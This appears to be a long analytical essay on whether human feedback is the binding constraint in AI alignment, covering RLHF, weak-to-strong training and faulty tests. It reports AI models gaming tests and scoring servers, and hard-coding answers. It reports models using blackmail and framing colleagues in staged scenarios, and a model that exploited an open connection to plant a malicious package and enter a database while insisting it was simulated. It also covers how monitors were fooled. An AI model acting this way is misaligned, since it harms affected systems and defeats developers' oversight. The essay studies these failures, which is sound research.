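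*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains both the successes and this failure. It shows that several methods without outside feedback all search, exactly or approximately, for answers that are jointly probable according to a pretrained model, so their supervision comes from that model. The theory predicts that such methods work when the model's probabilities fit the task well and fail otherwise.

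People don't need to label every example of a concept that a model already understands, but they must still choose the concept and check that the model understands it as they meant it. Jain and colleagues add that human values keep changing and that people are the authority on what they want. A good enough model might predict their answers, but only people could confirm that a prediction about a new question was right.

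### Helping people judge

Developers can also leave the judgement to people and make it easier. Researchers often test whether such help works with a design called sandwiching. People who lack the expertise for a task judge answers with AI help, and experts then provide more reliable labels to check those judgements against. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments at OpenAI, Leike (2024) warns that this check will stop working when developers can no longer hire anyone who can judge the answers more reliably.

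One of those experiments produced CriticGPT, a model that finds faults in computer code. People planted bugs in ChatGPT's answers and recorded them, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT by RLHF to point them out. It missed far fewer planted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT. Leike estimates that getting the same improvement from pretraining would take roughly 30 times more compute. OpenAI then asked people to tell correct programs from incorrect ones without running them. They did better on average with CriticGPT's help, but the difference could have been due to chance. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

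In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. Proponents hope a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose. According to Jain and colleagues, debate helped in earlier experiments only when the debaters knew something the judge did not.

Leike describes another approach, training models to give answers that are easy to check. One model is trained to solve maths problems correctly, another to get wrong solutions accepted, and a small model to tell the two kinds of solution apart. As this training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem judged solutions more accurately. When OpenAI instead trained a model only to be correct, people's accuracy fell. However, the model trained to give easily checked solutions solved fewer problems than it could have.

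The clearest evidence for assistance comes from Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had people and an AI rater check 1,918 factual sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgement, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with that verdict. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time.

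| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with unaided people on the 280 hard sentences | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with people who saw its evidence on the 280 hard sentences | 91.3% |

Only one of the nine kinds of help the researchers tried clearly improved on working alone. It showed people the AI's search results and selected quotations without its conclusion, and it raised individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but worse than people with no help when it was wrong. A debate between two versions of the AI made no clear difference, though the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides, and participants had twice as much to read as under any other condition.

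Some of the improvement in the last row of the table may come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, individuals' unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, which probably inflates the combined results slightly. The results broadly agree with Skywork's finding that the same annotators produce better labels with better tools, and practice also helped here.

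### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

Assistance may not be enough if models become much more capable than the people judging them. Researchers can't yet test that situation directly, so in weak-to-strong training they use a small model as the supervisor. The small model labels examples, a larger model trains on those labels, and the researchers measure the performance gap recovered (PGR):

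PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy that the larger model, the student, reaches when trained on true labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that copied all the teacher's mistakes would have a PGR of 0. A student can do better because irregular mistakes are hard to learn, and it may already have partly learned the rule behind the correct labels. Regular mistakes are easier to copy, so they should do more harm than irregular ones.

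Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this design at OpenAI in 2023. Leike recalls that students clearly surpassed their teachers on ordinary language tasks but barely did so when predicting which answer people would prefer, the task that matters most for RLHF. He took this as some evidence that RLHF would not scale to models more capable than their raters, though he noted that people are not small models.

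*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much better result, again on predicting preferences between chat answers, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

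The Claude agents had a second source of supervision, which people overseeing a model more capable than themselves would lack, so this result doesn't show that a weak supervisor sets almost no ceiling. The agents could send predictions for the test examples to a server as often as they liked, and the server returned a PGR computed from the true labels. Some agents recovered individual labels by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Others trained many versions of a model and kept the one that scored best. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but even an honest agent used the true labels whenever it dropped a method that scored badly.

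Tests on other data are more informative, because the agents had developed their methods on chat. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made coding worse. The researchers also tried one of the top methods, which estimates where the teacher tends to be wrong and corrects those labels using the student's own leanings, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. This method had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's accuracy by only half a point, which is within the noise. Sonnet 4's leanings were too weak to correct many labels, perhaps because the researchers had measured them too crudely. One failed trial doesn't show that such methods can't work on large models. The study shows that a student can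 far surpass a weak teacher if someone can tell which training method works, which the true labels made possible here.

A follow-up by Anthropic had a similar limitation. Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to correct a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, it found a set of just over 2,000 training examples that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on safety benchmarks. Anthropic's own procedure, used for the released version of Opus 4.8, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 came close with very little data, but it could use the benchmarks to check which attempts were succeeding. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have benchmarks.

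Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, came closer to isolating the effect of the judge on tasks with no answer key. They trained one model to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments, with a stronger model standing in for a human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores set the benchmark for improvement, but took on the order of 100,000 expert judgements. When each model trained instead on scores from a grader no stronger than itself, it achieved only 8% of the benchmark improvement in stories and 39% in plans, because it soon began to exploit the grader's errors.

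The researchers then taught the weak grader to reproduce the expert's written assessments, and updated it as the model's outputs changed. This achieved the full improvement with a third as many expert judgements for stories and a tenth as many for plans. Graders that learned only the expert's scores, without the reasons, were easier to exploit. The quality of the judge was therefore a binding constraint in both tasks, but far fewer good judgements than usual could be enough. The researchers measured success by the expert's scores, so they could not detect any blind spots the expert had.

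## Automatic checks, and failures that accurate feedback would not prevent

Some tasks do not need a person to judge every answer. Developers can check a maths answer against a known solution, if one exists, or run a program against its tests. The resulting training score, called a verifiable reward, does not depend on a rater who may be tired or mistaken.

### Training on tests

Suppose a developer wants a model to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. Someone writes three tests. The median of [3, 1, 2] should be 2, the median of [7] should be 7, and the median of [9, 4, 6, 1, 5] should be 5. The model writes eight programs, and each program earns 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each program with the rest of its group:

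advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight programs pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing program gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6, so training makes programs like the passing ones more likely. Once all eight pass, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing more from the task.

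Suppose one of the passing programs sorts the list and returns the middle element. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, when the median is 2.5. But all three test lists have an odd length, so this program earns the same reward as a correct one. So would a program that recognised the three lists and returned stored answers. No rater judged these programs, but whoever wrote the tests in effect judged them all in advance. Like a blind spot, an omission in a test affects every attempt.

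*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how common such omissions are in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Each task comes with tests and the fix the project's developers adopted. For 49 tasks, Rajan asked Claude models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch alongside the developers' fix to see whether the two behaved differently.

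| Model writing the patches | Tasks where a differing patch passed | Tasks where it differed on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the original fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The middle column probably overstates the problem, because a patch can differ from the original on some obscure input and still be acceptable. Other patches were plainly cheats, such as one that set the security options for a database connection only when the file names matched those in the test.

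Those models had instructions to cheat, but similar patches also appeared in data that developers had used for training. Rajan examined 873 patches from the training set of an open coding agent, whose creators had kept each patch because it passed its tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. AI reviewers judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and other ways of combining the reviews gave between 6.4% and 10.5%. One patch contained code to detect the test's random numbers and look up the answers in a prepared table. Rajan did not test whether training on such patches made the agent worse, and cites an experiment in which leaky tests changed performance on new problems by only 0.2 points.

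### Whether a faulty test is faulty human feedback

An advocate of the bottleneck claim can count these cases as evidence, because someone chose what to check, left something out and so rewarded wrong answers, just as a rater with a blind spot does. People are often the last safeguard too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, during a freeze of about a month that began in April 2026, the company flagged over 10% of the training environments in its production mix for problems such as hackable rewards and broken tasks. Each environment combines a task, the tools for doing it and the code that scores it. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from the company's automatic monitors, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer.

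The opposite view is that people who write tests often aren't giving feedback on a model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, are broken. Some tests pass incomplete fixes, and others fail correct programs because they require details missing from the task description. OpenAI points out that the projects' developers wrote many of these tests to check one specific change. The tests may have served that purpose well, and more careful raters would not have made them better at grading models. The rise from 22.4% to 57.8% in Rajan's audit is also hard to attribute to worse human judgement, because the tests stayed the same and only the model attacking them improved.

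The remedies differ as well. Rajan had a model write extra tests to catch wrong patches, but 61.9% of those tests also rejected the correct patch. When an AI judge said a new test would catch a wrong patch, it was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that Rajan could check by running the code. Running the candidate tests on both the correct and the wrong patch worked much better. In the coding agent's training data, this found a test that distinguished the two for 290 of 324 wrong patches. It required no new human judgements, but it relied on a correct patch that people had already supplied.

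"Human feedback" is more useful as a term for people's judgements of a model's outputs than for everything that people specify. Under the broader definition, nearly every training failure is a feedback failure, and no experiment could count against the claim that feedback quality is the binding constraint. Someone has to decide what counts as success under either definition, but the narrower one helps developers see what to fix. A developer who mistakes a bad test for a rating problem will hire better raters and leave the test unchanged.

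### Paying experts to define success

Much of the paid work has shifted towards making that decision. Early raters mostly ranked chat answers, but data companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI now also recruit professionals to write tasks and ways of grading them. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each.

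When a task has no single right answer, an expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a model uses to grade each answer. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might award five points for telling the user to call an ambulance, two for asking how long the pain has lasted, and minus five for suggesting a wait until morning. A model can apply this list to thousands of answers, so an hour of the doctor's time covers far more answers than it would if the doctor ranked them one by one, but any mistake in the list is repeated across those answers. Experts with different standards, like the three psychiatrists who rated mental-health answers, would also write different rubrics.

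Companies that sell expert judgement have an interest in saying that it is what AI lacks, so their claims are weak evidence. What their customers pay is better evidence, and suggests that developers expect expert work to improve their models. It doesn't suggest that expert work would improve them more than spending the same money on repairing faulty environments.

A model can also game a well-meant criterion. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had been piling up disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward that measured honesty badly. It had also begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic traced this habit to other environments, where the prompt did include a reviewer, so a habit that made some sense there had spread to tasks where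 it made none.

### Learning the wrong lesson from the right reward

A reward can be correct every time and still leave open which rule the model learns. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in CoinRun, a simple video game, by rewarding an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "run right" had earned identical rewards in training, so a more accurate reward could not have separated them, though training levels with the coin in other places could have.

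Casper and colleagues considered this one of the fundamental problems with the policy. Something like it may have affected Claude 4, whose alignment training was mostly RLHF on chat conversations. Anthropic found during training that the models could take harmful actions in staged dilemmas, such as ones involving blackmail. Even perfect ratings of chat answers would have contained little information about how a model should behave when it has access to someone's email.

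Reward hacking is a more direct test, because researchers can keep the reward fixed and change what the model learns from it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack rewards in its production coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built an open version of the experiment. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests incorrect and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to pass them. The prompt hinted that the model could cheat by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

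Jose and Stastny then looked for misconduct unrelated to passing tests. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In another, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a colleague for a compliance violation. An automated auditor also held 101 conversations with it that were designed to bring out bad behaviour.

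| Training | Cheats on tests | Misconduct elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating possible | Yes | Raised |
| Cheating possible, and the prompt says it is acceptable | Yes | About the same as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Cheating made impossible | No | Low |
| Documents calling cheating acceptable, then training with cheating possible | Yes | Highest |

In the second condition, the prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model was trained with the same flawed reward and still learned to cheat, but its behaviour elsewhere hardly suffered. A likely explanation is that the model had learned from its initial training text to associate cheating with other wrongdoing. Rewarding forbidden cheating would then reinforce the other wrongdoing too, while rewarding permitted cheating would not, because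 it implies nothing about the model's character.

The reward fits the definition of a binding constraint here, since fixing it prevented the harm in the third condition. But the prompt that permitted cheating also prevented most of the harm while the reward stayed the same, so the quality of the reward was not the only constraint. The comparison is imperfect because such a prompt can also change what the model writes during training, for example by making it cheat sooner.

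The fourth condition shows how little control developers have over this kind of generalisation. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. Afterwards, the model's answers favoured reward hacking, even when challenged in a debate. Yet once the model had learned to hack, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Some of the misconduct appeared before the model had learned to hack. This early misconduct was concentrated in the blackmail scenario, but the scores were still higher with the documents when the researchers excluded that scenario.

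A different set of documents had the intended effect. They described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, and models trained on them reasoned about ethics that way after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than undo an old one. This qualifies the result of *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which documents about a specification changed the values that models learned from identical training.

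It is uncertain how far these results carry over to other models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated Anthropic's experiment on four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the hacks, all four learned to cheat under most settings, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. One model framed its colleague in 27% of trials, while the largest barely changed. According to Jose and Stastny, these researchers also found no measurable benefit from a prompt that permitted cheating. The effect of changing the prompt is therefore good evidence that something besides the reward can matter, but such changes are not yet a dependable remedy.

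### What developers blame for recent misbehaviour

In 2026, several Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic (2026) investigated the causes and considered the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

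Anthropic found no single root cause, but it suspects that reward hacking contributed to some of this behaviour. The company calls defective training environments "disproportionately large contributors" to misalignment, though not the only ones. To test their effect, it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments where it knew or suspected that a model could cheat. This version carried out a simulated attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did so in any run. Bad rewards can therefore produce serious misconduct, but this does not establish that they caused Mythos 5's slanted reading of the evidence. Milder forms of that reasoning fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0% during its training, which would be unexpected if the rewards directly encouraged it.

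Another possible cause resembles the example of the coin at the end of the level. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place on mock websites and applications, where a model would be correct to conclude that nothing is real. Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned to reach this conclusion whenever they are unsure. No rater or test would have marked it wrong in training, because it became wrong only on the real internet.

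People's preferences also played a part. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with environments designed to teach restraint. In some of these environments, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Employees found the version trained without the environments much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving the environments out a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a point midway through the original run and added a broader set of these environments. On a scale where 10 is worst, biased reasoning fell from an average of 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. As with GPT-4o, people liked the less aligned version, but here they were choosing which model to release,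 and rating individual answers more carefully would not have changed that choice.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In Astra's system card, OpenAI treats it as an open question whether results from such tests generalise, and warns that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what they can show. OpenAI also says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The drop in flags is therefore evidence of better behaviour only to the extent that the monitors still catch serious misbehaviour.

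### Whether human supervision is still the central limit

In a post on the blog Windows on Theory, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that models have "arguably gone past the level" where reliable human supervision could make them safe, yet alignment keeps improving. Barak considers it perhaps the most important good news in AI safety that progress did not stall as RLHF became less effective. Barak's explanation is that models show little sign of scheming (secretly working against their developers), so developers can use them to monitor other models. Barak does not regard the problem as solved, because dishonesty and reward hacking remain and alignment is not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes.

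In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They describe the central challenge as amplifying human supervision so that it stays reliable when models do more than people can watch and know more than people can check. They argue that human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing the data to auditing the finished model. The five bottlenecks they list are bias, conflicting values, limited attention, limited expertise, and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. This is human feedback in the broad sense, which includes choosing between two versions of Mythos 5 as well as rating answers.

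The two positions are compatible on one point, since alignment can improve on average while people lose the ability to tell whether a particular model is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this could happen if AI agents took over alignment research, even without scheming. Much of that research has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of it is "systematically flawed", so undetected errors could add up to a convincing but false case that a model is safe. Barak also rejects the idea that current models are aligned well enough to take over this research.

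Anthropic's investigation provides evidence for both sides. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out. No team of people could have read them all, which fits Barak's view. But when Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The monitor could fail without either model scheming. Anthropic could measure the failure because it already knew the attack was real.
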